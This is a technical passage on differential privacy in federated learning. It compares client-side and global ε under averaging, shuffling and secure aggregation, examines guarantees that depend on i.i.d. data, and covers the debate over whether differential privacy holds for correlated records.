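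Even these conditions are not enough if the clients' losses have different curvature. Noise from early steps fades during training where the loss is strongly curved, while a record's effect builds up from step to step where the loss is nearly flat. Suppose hospital 7's loss is quadratic with a tenth of the curvature of the other 99 hospitals' losses, and all take 100 local steps. At a learning rate that the lemma allows, the privacy parameter for a record at hospital 7 can be about 0.25μ in the average instead of 0.1μ. Auddy and colleagues assume i.i.d. data, which would make the curvatures similar, but differential privacy has to hold for any data.

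Averaging reliably adds privacy when each client contributes a single noisy gradient per round. It also does so under client-level protection, where the client adds noise only to its finished, clipped update, so the noise cannot affect any gradient in that round, however many steps the client takes. For ordinary DP-SGD with several local steps, it is safe to claim only the client's own guarantee.

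Heikkilä's experiments show how much a valid proof would be worth. They compare one local step per round with one pass through the local data (about 11 to 20 steps) at the same stated ε:

| Task | Clients | Accuracy gain from more local steps |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network on Fashion-MNIST | 10, i.i.d. | About 16 percentage points |
| Linear classifier on pretrained CIFAR-10 features | 10, i.i.d. | About 4 points |
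| Income prediction from US census data | 51 regions, non-i.i.d. | About 4 points |

On CIFAR-10, training with one local step needed roughly ten times as many rounds to reach a similar accuracy. The accuracy gains from longer local training are real, but the ε stated for it depends on the faulty theorem. The true leakage may be close to that ε, since ordinary losses are much less extreme than the counterexample.

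### Hidden participation and shuffling

Averaging can also add privacy if the observer does not know who took part. Suppose a client joins a round with probability $p$ and its update is ε₀-DP. If the observer cannot tell whether the client joined, the guarantee for the round improves to

$$\varepsilon = \ln\!\big(1 + p\,(e^{\varepsilon_0} - 1)\big).$$

For small ε₀ this is about $p\varepsilon_0$. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation*, use a version in which each client decides in secret whether to join. The server sees only the aggregate and the number of updates. They also count the random choice of local data. If a client uses a fraction $q$ of its records in a round, their bound is

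$$\varepsilon \le \ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{p}{1-\delta'}\big(e^{2q\varepsilon_0} - 1\big)\Big),$$

where δ′ bounds the chance that the number of participants is far from its average. With $p$ = 0.5, $q$ = 0.2 and ε₀ = 1, this gives ε ≈ 0.22 per round. But δ′ also adds to the total δ in every round. For their 100 clients it is 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, so the total passes their target of 10⁻⁴ within 14 rounds.

Averaging can add privacy only if the noise can hide a client's whole contribution. If a children's hospital visibly shifts the average whenever it joins, an observer can tell which rounds it joined, and its records gain no privacy from the other clients. Li and colleagues clip and add noise to everything a client releases, so their noise can hide the client's presence. DP-SGD noise that protects only single records generally cannot hide a whole client.

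Shuffling is another source of privacy. A shuffler removes the senders' names and mixes the messages, so each client's report hides among the others. A sum reveals even less than a shuffled list, so the same bounds apply to secure aggregation. McMillan and colleagues call this the aggregate model. If each of $n$ clients uses the same ε₀-DP mechanism, the sum is (ε, δ)-DP with

$$\varepsilon \le \ln\!\left(1 + (e^{\varepsilon_0}-1)\left(\frac{4\sqrt{2\ln(4/\delta)}}{\sqrt{(e^{\varepsilon_0}+1)\,n}} + \frac{4}{n}\right)\right),$$

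provided that $\varepsilon_0 \le \ln\!\big(\tfrac{n}{8\ln(2/\delta)} - 1\big)$. A tighter numerical calculation shows that reports with ε₀ = 3 give at most (1, 10⁻⁶)-DP once more than 1,000 people take part.

This theorem does not depend on the shape of the noise, so it could cover an update from any number of local steps. But ε₀ must bound the effect of replacing all of a client's data, not just one record. This requirement suits phones better than hospitals, whose models may differ too much for one to be mistaken for another.

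The table compares the three sources of privacy for clients whose whole updates have ε = 1, with δ = 10⁻⁵. The Gaussian row starts from (1, 10⁻⁵)-DP updates, and the other two rows start from updates with δ = 0.

| Source of privacy | ε with 100 clients | ε with 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of independent Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| Hidden participation with $p$ = 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
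| Shuffling or aggregation, by the formula above | 1 (no gain proved) | 0.17 |

At ε₀ = 1, the shuffling formula requires at least 364 clients. Gaussian noise gives the best result here because the calculation uses its exact distribution, while the shuffling bound must hold for every ε₀-DP mechanism. The privacy gained from hiding who participates does not increase with more clients unless each client joins less often. Bienstock and colleagues avoid both sampling and shuffling because these methods rely on assumptions about how the system handles data that often do not hold in practice.

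### Client-side and global ε in recent systems

Published results are hard to compare because many papers quote only one of the two figures. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation*, for example, has a survey table that covers more than 70 papers and gives a single range of ε for each. The next table gives both figures for several recent designs. In it, δ is either zero or 10⁻⁵, except that Li and colleagues use 10⁻⁴.

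| Design | Client-side ε | Global ε | What the global figure needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auddy and colleagues: FedSGD with 80 clients, whole run | 10 (μ = 2) | 0.8 (μ ≈ 0.22) | Weights proportional to record counts |
| Heikkilä: average of 10 models, one local step each | 5 | 0.64 | Disjoint data, secure aggregation |
| Li and colleagues: one round with $p$ = 0.5, $q$ = 0.2 | 1 | 0.22 | Secret participation, secure aggregation |
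| Xu and colleagues: 100 clients sharing the noise for a 1-GDP sum | 92 (μ = 10) | 4.4 (μ = 1) | Secure aggregation, honest noise from all clients |
| *Scalable and Private Federated Learning* | ε | ε | Post-processing only |

Auddy and colleagues set only the client-side μ in their experiments, so the global value comes from their lemma. The row for Xu and colleagues comes from applying their noise-sharing method to the running example, and the row for Li and colleagues from evaluating their formula.

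In Heikkilä's calculation for one local step, averaging two models lowers ε from 5 to 2.78, and averaging five lowers it to 1.22. The models don't have to be trained jointly. For example, hospitals that each trained a classifier on their own patients could publish only the average, as long as nobody releases the separate models.

*Scalable and Private Federated Learning* splits each noisy update among several servers so that the main server reconstructs only the sum, but it gives the same privacy guarantee for the sum as for a single update. The clients add Laplace noise, and a sum of Laplace variables is not Laplace, so proving a smaller ε for the sum would require a separate calculation. The paper's guarantee is conservative, but it still holds if the secure aggregation fails.

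## Checking whether a guarantee depends on i.i.d. client data

In the guarantees so far, the clients or the server add noise, so ε holds for any data. Some privacy claims rely instead on randomness in the other clients' data. The server publishes an exact average, and the claim is that nobody can pick out one client's contribution because the others vary unpredictably. These claims therefore depend on how the client data are distributed.

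### An exact average of 100 numbers

Suppose each of the 100 hospitals holds one number, and the server publishes the exact average. An attacker knows that the numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, but knows none of the numbers. The attacker wants to find out which of two values, $2s$ apart, is hospital 7's number.

The sum of the other 99 numbers has standard deviation $\sqrt{99}\,s$, so the attacker has to tell apart two normal distributions whose means are 2/√99 ≈ 0.2 standard deviations apart. The average therefore appears to be 0.2-GDP without any added noise.

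This calculation needs independent numbers, but they do not have to be identically distributed. If hospital $j$'s number has standard deviation $s_j$ and hospital $i$'s number can change by Δ, then

$$\mu_i = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sum_{j \ne i} s_j^2}}.$$

The means don't affect μ because the attacker knows them, but the standard deviations do. If the other 99 numbers had a standard deviation of $s/10$, μ would be 2.

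Small changes to the example destroy the guarantee:

| Change to the example | μ for hospital 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| The attacker knows 90 of the other 99 numbers | 0.67 |
| The attacker knows all 99 | Infinite |
| Any two hospitals' numbers have a correlation of 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Each hospital sends 10,000 independent numbers | 20 |
| Hospital 7's two possible values are $30s$ apart | 3.0 |

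An attacker who knows some of the other hospitals' numbers can subtract their contribution from the average, which leaves less uncertainty to hide hospital 7's number. Ordinary differential privacy has to hold even against an attacker who knows all 99 of the other numbers.

Correlation hurts because hospital 7's number now carries information about the others. If a flu season raises all the numbers together, a high value at hospital 7 makes a high total more likely, beyond its own contribution. With correlation ρ between any two of $N$ hospitals,

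$$\mu = \frac{\Delta}{s}\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{(N-1)(1-\rho)}}.$$

At ρ = 0.5 this is about 2 for 100 hospitals and also for a million, so adding clients no longer helps.

If each hospital contributes $d$ numbers and each number can change by $2s$, μ is $2\sqrt{d/(N-1)}$. μ grows with $d$ because each additional number gives the attacker more evidence, and a neural network has far more parameters than a federation has clients.

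A second release can also undo the protection, as with the two sickle cell queries. If hospital 7 misses the next round and the other hospitals' numbers stay the same, subtracting the second total from the first gives hospital 7's number.

### The average leakage of secure aggregation

Secure aggregation without noise is this same exact average, with model updates in place of single numbers. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, measure its leakage as mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing the aggregate reduces uncertainty about one client's update, on average. For one round of FedSGD with $N$ clients and batches of $B$ records, they prove a bound of the form

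$$I \le \frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B} + \frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant that depends on the gradients' distribution, and $d^*$ is the rank of the gradient covariance matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which gradients vary. This rank can be much smaller than the number of parameters. The first term corrects for gradients that are not Gaussian. The second term is the exact leakage when the updates are independent and Gaussian with the same covariance, and it is about 0.007 bits in the example with one number per hospital.

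Both terms shrink roughly as $1/N$. Colluding clients and dropouts no longer count towards $N$. The bound for $T$ rounds is $T$ times as large as the bound for one round.

The theorem assumes i.i.d. client data. Elkordy and colleagues explain that the proof uses a central limit theorem, which measures how quickly a sum of independent random vectors approaches a Gaussian. Versions of that theorem exist for vectors that are independent but not identically distributed. The proof therefore requires independence, but the assumption of identical distributions mainly keeps the formula readable, because without it the bound would depend in a complicated way on the moments of all $N$ distributions.

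Independence is also hard to maintain during training. *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* notes that independent client data make the updates independent in the first round. After that, every client starts from a global model that depends on everyone's data, and trains on its own records again. The proof by Elkordy and colleagues also needs the gradient's components to be independent after rescaling, or a similar regularity condition. They acknowledge that the gradient-noise models that support this condition assume smooth losses, which excludes many deep networks.

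In the experiments, 50 clients hold random equal shares of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and a small neural network estimates the mutual information. With FedSGD, batches of 32 images and more than 20 participating clients, one round leaks less than 2% of the information in a client's batch on MNIST and less than 5% on CIFAR-10. With FedAvg, one round leaks less than 0.1% of the information in a client's whole dataset. Leakage also falls as more clients participate when the data is non-i.i.d., both on CIFAR-10 with unequal class proportions and on handwritten characters with one writer per client. The average leakage therefore seems fairly robust to non-i.i.d. data.

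### Why a few per cent on average can be a whole record

By Elkordy and colleagues' estimate, a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images contains 32 × 1,403 ≈ 45,000 bits. Five per cent of that is about 2,200 bits, which is more than one image contains. For a client with 1,000 images, 0.1% is one image. The percentages alone therefore cannot rule out that an image leaked in full, though the measurements do not show that one did. Differential privacy limits the privacy loss for each record separately, so protecting 31 images well does not make up for exposing another.

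Mutual information also averages over the procedure's randomness. A procedure that published a client's entire batch in 1% of rounds and nothing in the others would leak, on average, about 1% of the batch's information per round. Differential privacy with δ = 10⁻⁵ would not allow this procedure.

Elkordy and colleagues added noise to the aggregated update of a linear MNIST model and found that average leakage barely changed between very different levels of differential privacy. With 1,000 clients, the leakage was 0.046% with noise for ε = 5,000 and 0.034% with noise for ε = 5, although ε = 5,000 gives no meaningful worst-case guarantee. They recommend small amounts of noise because accuracy stayed above 90% at ε = 5,000 and fell below 50% at ε = 10. That loss of accuracy is a good reason to want a weaker standard, but low average leakage does not establish differential privacy.

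Elkordy and colleagues themselves give a counterexample in which four clients send updates and the last quarter of the parameters is zero in the first three. Any non-zero value there must come from client 4, so changing client 4's data can produce an aggregate that was impossible before, and no finite ε exists. They argue that this is very unlikely with i.i.d. clients, whose updates tend to use the same parameters. It is easier to imagine with non-i.i.d. clients, for instance if only one hospital treats a disease and the model has parameters for that disease's code.

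### When secure aggregation alone gives differential privacy

*Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (Zhang and Psounis, 2024) turns the counterexample into a necessary condition for differential privacy. When one record is replaced, the new record's gradient must be a combination of the gradients the clients already had. Otherwise the aggregate can move in a direction that was previously impossible, and the server can tell that the record changed. (ε, δ)-DP then fails for every δ below the probability that the record is in the batch. For a hospital with 1,000 records and batches of 50, that probability is 5%, far above any acceptable δ.

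Large models rarely meet the condition. One hundred hospitals with 1,000 records each have 100,000 gradients, which span at most 100,000 dimensions. A network with a million parameters has at least 900,000 dimensions outside that span, and a new record's gradient can point partly into them.

Zhang and Psounis also prove a sufficient condition, but only when each client gives its records random Gaussian weights. Ordinary random batches do not qualify because they can produce only finitely many updates. The proof holds the data fixed and takes the randomness from the weights, so it does not need i.i.d. clients. Let each of $N$ clients have $D$ records and clip gradients to length $C$, and let $B$ set the amount of randomness, as a batch size would. In Rényi differential privacy of order α, the loss per round is at most

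$$\frac{\alpha C^2}{D\Lambda - \alpha C^2}\left(\frac{2B}{D} + \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\right), \qquad \Lambda = \lambda_1 + \cdots + \lambda_N.$$

$\lambda_i$ is the smallest eigenvalue of client $i$'s gradient covariance matrix. It measures the spread of the client's gradients in the direction where they vary least, and therefore how well they hide a change in that direction. Adding clients increases the sum Λ and reduces the privacy loss.

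The formula applies only if every $\lambda_i$ is positive, which requires a client to have at least as many records as the model has parameters. Even then, the guarantee depends on the data. For 100 hospitals with 1,000 records each, $B$ = 50 and a model with only 100 parameters, the formula gives about (0.08, 10⁻⁵)-DP per round in the best case, where gradients vary equally in all directions. If the gradients vary a hundredth as much in one direction, ε rises to about 2.5, and at a thousandth the theorem no longer applies.

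Zhang and Psounis also consider the case where all gradients lie in a smaller subspace, which is roughly true for large networks. The same formula then holds within the subspace, provided a new record's gradient lies there too. Checking this centrally would require seeing the individual gradients, which secure aggregation is supposed to hide.

They conclude that clients still have to add noise, and propose adding it only in directions where the gradients vary too little. In this "water-filling" method, each client computes its gradient covariance and adds enough noise to raise every eigenvalue below a target σ² to that target. This reduces the noise only slightly for large models. A client with 1,200 records and a digit classifier with 7,850 parameters has no gradient variation in at least 6,650 directions (about 85% of the total), so it must add the full noise in all of those.

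In a test with 50 clients on MNIST, water-filling with Gaussian weights was more accurate than random batches with ordinary noise at the same privacy level. Ordinary noise on full-batch gradients was more accurate still, and it does not require an eigenvalue decomposition. The method is therefore evidence that other clients' randomness can replace some noise in principle, but there is not yet a practical reason to rely on that randomness.

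### Attacks on the aggregate

*Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* tests the exact sum. The server knows two updates that a client might have sent and must decide which one is in the sum. The server simulates 25,000 client updates to estimate their mean and covariance, treats the sum of the other clients' updates as Gaussian noise, and picks the likelier candidate. The test uses the pair of simulated updates that is easiest to tell apart, so it measures the privacy of unusual clients.

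The experiment covers the first round of FedAvg, which is the hardest to attack because the server has no information from earlier rounds. The data are i.i.d. across 100 clients, of which 60, 70 or 90 take part. On an income-prediction task with a model of only 210 parameters, the attack's false-alarm and miss rates could both be as low as 0.5%, which corresponds to μ ≈ 5.2. Raising the number of participants from 60 to 90 improved privacy only slightly. The attack did even better on handwritten digits with a 7,850-parameter model.

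The theory in the same paper explains why. If an update can be any vector up to a fixed length, the μ of the Gaussian approximation is at least $2\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ parameters and $n$ other clients. With 89 other clients, this lower bound is 3.1 for the small model and 19 for the larger one. Sending the model in smaller pieces does not help, because the privacy losses of the pieces add up.

These results are consistent with the low average leakage that Elkordy and colleagues measured, because most updates can be well hidden while the two most distinctive ones are easy to tell apart. The paper argues that independent updates are the best case for privacy, since dependence makes the sum more revealing. This is true for the positive correlations one would expect between hospitals, but not for every kind of dependence. For example, if two clients' numbers always cancel, their sum reveals nothing.

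Other attacks exploit more than one sum. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) shows that an observer who follows the protocol can often link confidential information to a particular client. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021), a dishonest server attacks individual clients' training data however many clients take part, even if the aggregation protocol is perfect. According to Zhang and Psounis, such attacks push different clients' updates into different subspaces, so the other updates no longer hide the target's.

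Recent applied work treats the released result as a separate privacy risk. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) combines summaries of immune cells from several institutions under secure aggregation, then runs a membership-inference attack on the output. The attack uses the fact that donors who contributed data tend to fit the released model more closely than other people do. It can reveal a leak, but its failure would not guarantee privacy.

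### Privacy definitions that include a data distribution

Some researchers have changed the definition of privacy so that an attacker's uncertainty about the data can count toward the guarantee. Noiseless privacy, introduced in 2011, treats every record except the target's as drawn from a distribution. It requires the output distribution to stay close to the same when the target's record changes from one value to another. If the attacker knows every other record, this definition becomes ordinary differential privacy.

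*Towards Extending Noiseless Privacy* (Grining and Klonowski, 2016) gives explicit values of ε and δ for exact sums. For 100 independent yes/no records with a 50% chance of "yes", its formula gives about (1, 5 × 10⁻⁵)-DP in this weaker sense. The result depends heavily on the 50% chance. If only 1% of people have a disease, the other 99 records are all "no" with probability 0.37. In that case, the published count is 0 if the target is healthy and 1 if not, so δ must be at least 0.37.

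Their theorem for independent values with arbitrary distributions does not require the distributions to be identical, but its δ always exceeds $0.8/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ records, so reaching δ = 10⁻⁵ would take at least 6.4 billion records. They also give a weaker bound for values that depend on each other in small groups, such as the salaries of graduates who work at the same company.

*Statistical Privacy* (2025) also shows that when δ = 0, uncertainty about the data barely reduces the noise needed. An exact proportion needs about as much Laplace noise as under ordinary differential privacy, because a very unlikely dataset, such as one where every other answer is "no", can still reveal the target's answer. The noise can be reduced substantially only by letting δ cover such cases.

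Repeated releases are even harder to protect, because each answer reveals something about the records whose randomness was supposed to hide any one person's data. Breutigam and Reischuk (2026), in *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy*, note that the original work on noiseless privacy avoided this problem by assuming that the database changes substantially between queries. Breutigam and Reischuk instead split the records at random and answer each query from a separate part. A hospital with 1,000 records and 20 training rounds would use 50 records per round, each only once. Ordinary federated training reuses all its records, so this result does not cover it.

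When records are correlated, the privacy definitions themselves can give misleading results. Desfontaines's PhD thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, gives an example in which all records share an unknown average of either +1 or −1. The published mean reveals which one it is. Under noiseless privacy, this counts as a breach of each person's privacy, although no individual record has much effect on the mean. An attacker who already knows the shared average learns almost nothing about a person, so under this definition an attacker with more background knowledge counts as weaker.

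Distributional differential privacy is meant to fix this by requiring that a simulator without the target's record could produce nearly the same output. But if every record has an exact duplicate, the simulator can copy the duplicate, so publishing the whole database satisfies the definition. In federated learning, this could happen if two hospitals held each patient's record. The thesis therefore recommends such definitions only when the attacker's background knowledge is independent of the sensitive information.

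Triastcyn and Faltings (2019), in *Federated Learning with Bayesian Differential Privacy*, keep the added noise but calculate the privacy loss differently. Their definition compares datasets that differ in a record drawn at random from the data distribution, whereas ordinary differential privacy allows any record. Their privacy accountant estimates the typical loss from a sample of real updates and includes the risk of underestimating it in δ.

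Bayesian accounting gives a smaller ε than ordinary accounting for the same noise when clients are similar. With 100 clients and non-i.i.d. MNIST data, ordinary accounting gave ε = 8 and Bayesian accounting gave ε = 4, both at δ = 10⁻³. Accuracy was 78% under the ordinary budget and 88% under the Bayesian one, partly because Triastcyn and Faltings stopped some runs early when the ordinary budget ran out. With i.i.d. data, the Bayesian ε was 2.

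This gain comes with weaker protection for people with unusual data. In ordinary differential privacy, δ limits the failure probability for every record. In the Bayesian version, δ also covers the chance of drawing an unusual record, so a small group of people could have no protection. At δ = 10⁻³, this group could be 100 of the 100,000 patients at 100 hospitals. Triastcyn and Faltings say this δ might be reasonable for 100 clients but not for tens of thousands of records, and use δ = 10⁻⁵ for single records.

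Triastcyn and Faltings motivate their Bayesian definition of differential privacy with a town resident whose income is orders of magnitude above everyone else's. At ε = 5, an attacker who sees the noisy mean income could in the worst case infer with 99.3% confidence that this person lives there. A large ε therefore offers little reassurance, but the Bayesian definition protects people like this resident least. Triastcyn and Faltings also warn that their definition can understate the privacy loss if the data distribution changes over time, and that a guarantee for whole clients does not imply one for records.

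### A test for any claim

A reader can check whether a guarantee depends on the data distribution by changing the distribution in the proof and seeing whether ε changes. The most revealing change is to fix all the other clients' data at values the attacker knows. A second is to let the target's record take any value.

| Claim | Change to the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clients clip their updates and add noise | Make the hospitals as different as possible | ε stays the same |
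| Secure aggregation hides an exact sum | Fix the other clients' data at known values | No finite ε |
| Gaussian record weights (Zhang and Psounis) | Reduce the gradients' spread in one direction | ε rises, then the theorem fails |
| Bayesian differential privacy | Give the target a very unusual record | δ may absorb the entire loss |

The formula for ε in a paper usually shows whether the guarantee depends on i.i.d. client data. If the formula contains only the clipping threshold, the noise level, the sampling rate and the number of steps, privacy does not depend on the i.i.d. assumption, even if the accuracy theorem does. If it contains the variance of the client data, an eigenvalue of their gradients or an average over a data distribution, the guarantee holds only for data that match the assumption.

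## Stating what the guarantee means when people's records are correlated

When hospitals add noise, the guarantee is the same for any data, including data in which patients at different hospitals are related or caught the same infection. Even so, researchers have argued since 2011 about whether differential privacy "assumes" independent records. Jiang, Pei and colleagues (2021), in the survey *Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis*, state that it does. Maßny, Bitar and colleagues (2025), in *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect*, write that the original definition's guarantees are "only meaningful for independent records".

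The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about what a privacy guarantee should limit. Differential privacy limits how much a person's own record can affect the output, whatever the data look like. An attacker may also learn about that person from other people's records, and the limit on this depends on how the records are correlated.

### The argument that differential privacy needs independence

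Kifer and Machanavajjhala started the dispute with an example that Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025) retell in *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage*. Bob is in a medical database, and his sensitive attribute is a whole number $j$. The attacker doesn't know $j$, but knows that the database contains $10{,}000 \times j$ cancer patients. The database publishes the number of cancer patients with Laplace noise of scale 10, which is 0.1-DP. The noise is typically about ten patients, so the attacker can divide the published count by 10,000, round it, and almost certainly get Bob's attribute. Deleting Bob's record would not help him, because it changes the count by at most one.

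Kifer and Machanavajjhala's no-free-lunch theorem generalises this problem. In lecture slides, Machanavajjhala (2012) summarises it by saying that nobody can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose and what the attacker knows. "Privacy" here means that the output reveals little about a person by any route.

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019) write in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* that Kifer and Machanavajjhala wanted a guarantee that hides all evidence of a person's participation. Suppose Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two become friends there. Deleting Bob's own links leaves the link between Alice and Charlie, which is also evidence that he took part. Kifer and Machanavajjhala concluded that one record can contain all such evidence only if the records are independent, though not necessarily identically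 distributed. Even this view therefore does not require i.i.d. data.

### A sum of two related records

Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal (2016), in *Dependence Makes You Vulnerable*, give an example with numbers. A database holds two records between 0 and 1. They are related by

$$D_2 = 0.5\,D_1 + 0.5\,X,$$

where $D_1$ and $X$ are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The database publishes $D_1 + D_2$ with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. Changing one record moves the sum by at most 1, so the result is ε-DP.

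Now suppose an attacker knows the formula but neither record, and wants to tell whether $D_1$ is 0 or 1. If it is 0, the sum is $0.5X$. If it is 1, then $D_2 = 0.5 + 0.5X$ and the sum is $1.5 + 0.5X$. The whole distribution shifts by 1.5, so the probability of an output can change by a factor of $e^{1.5\varepsilon}$, as it does for any published value below 0. At ε = 1 this factor is about 4.5, compared with 2.7 for independent records.

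Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal describe an attacker who knows every other record and how the records depend on each other. The calculation does not fit that attacker, because it averages over the unknown $X$. An attacker who knew that $D_2$ = 0.9 could work out before any release that $D_1$ is at least 0.8, and the published sum would then change the odds by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ instead of $e^{1.5\varepsilon}$.

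Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal's remedy is dependent differential privacy, which treats two datasets as neighbours if one record changes and the records that depend on it change too. If a record and those that depend on it number $L$ in total, multiplying the noise by $L$ is enough to achieve this guarantee, which gives a scale of 2/ε in the example. They reduce this to 1.5/ε by measuring how strongly the records depend on each other. A later paper, *Dependent differential privacy for correlated data*, shows that ordinary differential privacy with a smaller ε also achieves the guarantee, and ε/1.5 is small enough in the example.

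In their blog post *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal acknowledge that their method assumes the database owner and the attacker both know exactly how the records depend on each other. The guarantee still holds if the owner overestimates this dependence, but it can fail if the owner underestimates it. A group of hospitals would find the dependence hard to estimate, because it rarely knows which of its patients are related.

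### What differential privacy limits for any data

In a comment under the blog post, Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected to the sentence that differential privacy mechanisms "assume" independent records. McSherry's reason was that the guarantee holds without that assumption. The guarantee is that no disclosure will happen as a result of a person taking part. In McSherry's terms, it conceals the data *from* each individual but not the data *about* each individual. For example, a study showing that smoking damages health reveals something about every smoker, including those who did not take part.

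Prateek Mittal accepted the distinction but answered that designers do not consider it when they apply differential privacy to social and genetic data. Removing your genome from a database may not protect your secret if a close relative's genome is still there, so people may not get the protection they expect. This is a fair criticism of how people describe the guarantee, but it does not show that the guarantee fails.

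Tschantz and colleagues make McSherry's position precise. They distinguish between *observing* that a record has the value $d$ and *setting* it to $d$, which they write as do($D_i = d$), following Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Let $D_{-i}$ stand for all the other records. The probabilities of an output $o$ are then

$$\Pr[o \mid \mathrm{do}(D_i = d)] = \sum_{d_{-i}} \Pr[D_{-i} = d_{-i}]\;\Pr[M(d, d_{-i}) = o],$$

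$$\Pr[o \mid D_i = d] = \sum_{d_{-i}} \Pr[D_{-i} = d_{-i} \mid D_i = d]\;\Pr[M(d, d_{-i}) = o].$$

Setting a record doesn't change the distribution of the others, so the weights in the top sum are the same for $d$ and $d'$. Since differential privacy limits the ratio to $e^{\varepsilon}$ for each fixed $d_{-i}$, it also limits the ratio of the sums to $e^{\varepsilon}$. This proof works for any distribution, however strongly the records are correlated. Tschantz and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the limit holds for every population, the mechanism is ε-DP with the same ε.

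Observing a record, unlike setting it, gives information about the other records, so the weights in the bottom sum change with $d$. In the two-record example, setting $D_1$ to 1 instead of 0 moves the sum by 1, while observing 1 instead of 0 moves it by 1.5. The guarantee is therefore ε for setting $D_1$ and 1.5ε for observing it.

The causal reading covers changes to a person's record, not changes to the fact the record describes. Tschantz and colleagues give the example of Ada and her son Byron, who both answer a survey about a genetic disease. Changing Ada's answer has an effect of at most ε. Changing Ada's genes could also change Byron's genes, and therefore his answer, so the effect can reach 2ε.

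The guarantee can also be stated in terms of an attacker's beliefs without assuming anything about the data. Shiva Kasiviswanathan and Adam Smith compare what an attacker believes after a release that used a person's real record with what the attacker would believe if it had used a fake record or none. Tschantz and colleagues explain that differential privacy keeps the two close, whatever the attacker knew beforehand. Both may still be far from what the attacker believed before the release.

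### Testing the claim that the guarantee fails

Differential privacy does not assume that records are independent. The definitions of (ε, δ)-DP and its Gaussian and Rényi versions all compare outputs on two fixed datasets and involve no data distribution, so the guarantees still hold when records are correlated. They can be said to fail only in the sense that an attacker may infer more than μ or ε suggests.

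In an example from Maßny and colleagues, two people have related yes/no records, and one withholds theirs while the other publishes. If the published record is "yes", the odds that the withheld record is also "yes" double, which raises the log-odds by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The withheld record's own ε is still 0, because it had no effect on the output. Information about it does leak, but only because the other person chose to publish.

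Attack experiments can also mix up the two quantities. Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal used location data from 6,969 users of the social network Gowalla to simulate a provider that publishes the centres of clusters of users' locations with Laplace noise. They showed that an attacker who also uses friendships can infer a user's location more accurately. In the comments under the blog post, Changchang Liu confirmed that the measured leakage for this attacker is above zero even at ε = 0. The output does not depend on the data at ε = 0, so this leakage must come from what the attacker already knew.

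### How much more an attacker can infer

Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, connect the two quantities. They call a release ν-inferentially private for a person if seeing the output multiplies the attacker's odds between any two values of that person's record by at most $e^{\nu}$. For an ε-DP release:

- If the records are independent given what the attacker knows, ν = ε.
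- If two people always have the same value, like identical twins, ν can be 2ε.
- If all $n$ people always have the same value, ν can be $n\varepsilon$.

The condition "given what the attacker knows" matters even for i.i.d. data. If an attacker does not know how common a disease is, each record is evidence about the overall rate, and so about the other records. The records are then not independent given what the attacker knows. An i.i.d. assumption therefore gives ν = ε only against an attacker who already knows the common distribution.

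For yes/no records with positive correlation (in a strong sense that two positively correlated records always meet), Ghosh and Kleinberg derive the exact worst case. Suppose that two relatives' records match with probability $p \ge 0.5$, whichever value the first has, and that the releases are $\varepsilon_1$-DP for the first relative's record and $\varepsilon_2$-DP for the second's. With everyone else independent of them, the formula for the first relative becomes

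$$\nu = \varepsilon_1 + \ln\frac{p\,e^{\varepsilon_2} + 1 - p}{(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon_2} + p}.$$

At $\varepsilon_1 = \varepsilon_2 = 1$ it gives:

| Chance that the records match | ν |
|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 1 |
| 60% | 1.19 |
| 75% | 1.47 |
| 90% | 1.78 |
| 100% | 2 |

The added term is at most $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the amount the attacker would learn from seeing the second relative's full record. Adding Laplace noise to a simple sum reaches the worst case, so these figures do not depend on a contrived mechanism.

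For large groups with weak correlations, the bound of $n\varepsilon$ is much too loose. Ghosh and Kleinberg define the influence of one record on another as half the logarithm of the largest factor by which changing the first can change the probabilities of the second's values, with all other records fixed. If the influences on each person add up to at most $1-\delta$ (a different δ from the one in (ε, δ)-DP), then ν is at most 2ε/δ. For example, if five contacts each have an influence of 0.1 on a patient, the sum is 0.5 and ν is at most 4ε, even with a million patients. This bound is loose for very weak correlations, since it gives 2ε for independent records. If the influences add up to more than 1, ν/ε can grow without limit.

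### Two relatives at two hospitals

Ghosh and Kleinberg's model also covers people whose records are in different databases, so it applies to federated averaging. In the earlier example, hospitals A, B and C have ε = 1, 2 and 8. If a patient at A has a sister at C and their records match 75% of the time, the effect of the patient's own record is still limited to ε = 1, but the formula's bound on what an attacker can infer about the patient is ν ≈ 2.1. If the sisters' records always matched, that bound would be 9. These bounds hold for an attacker who sees every update, and so also for one who sees only the average.

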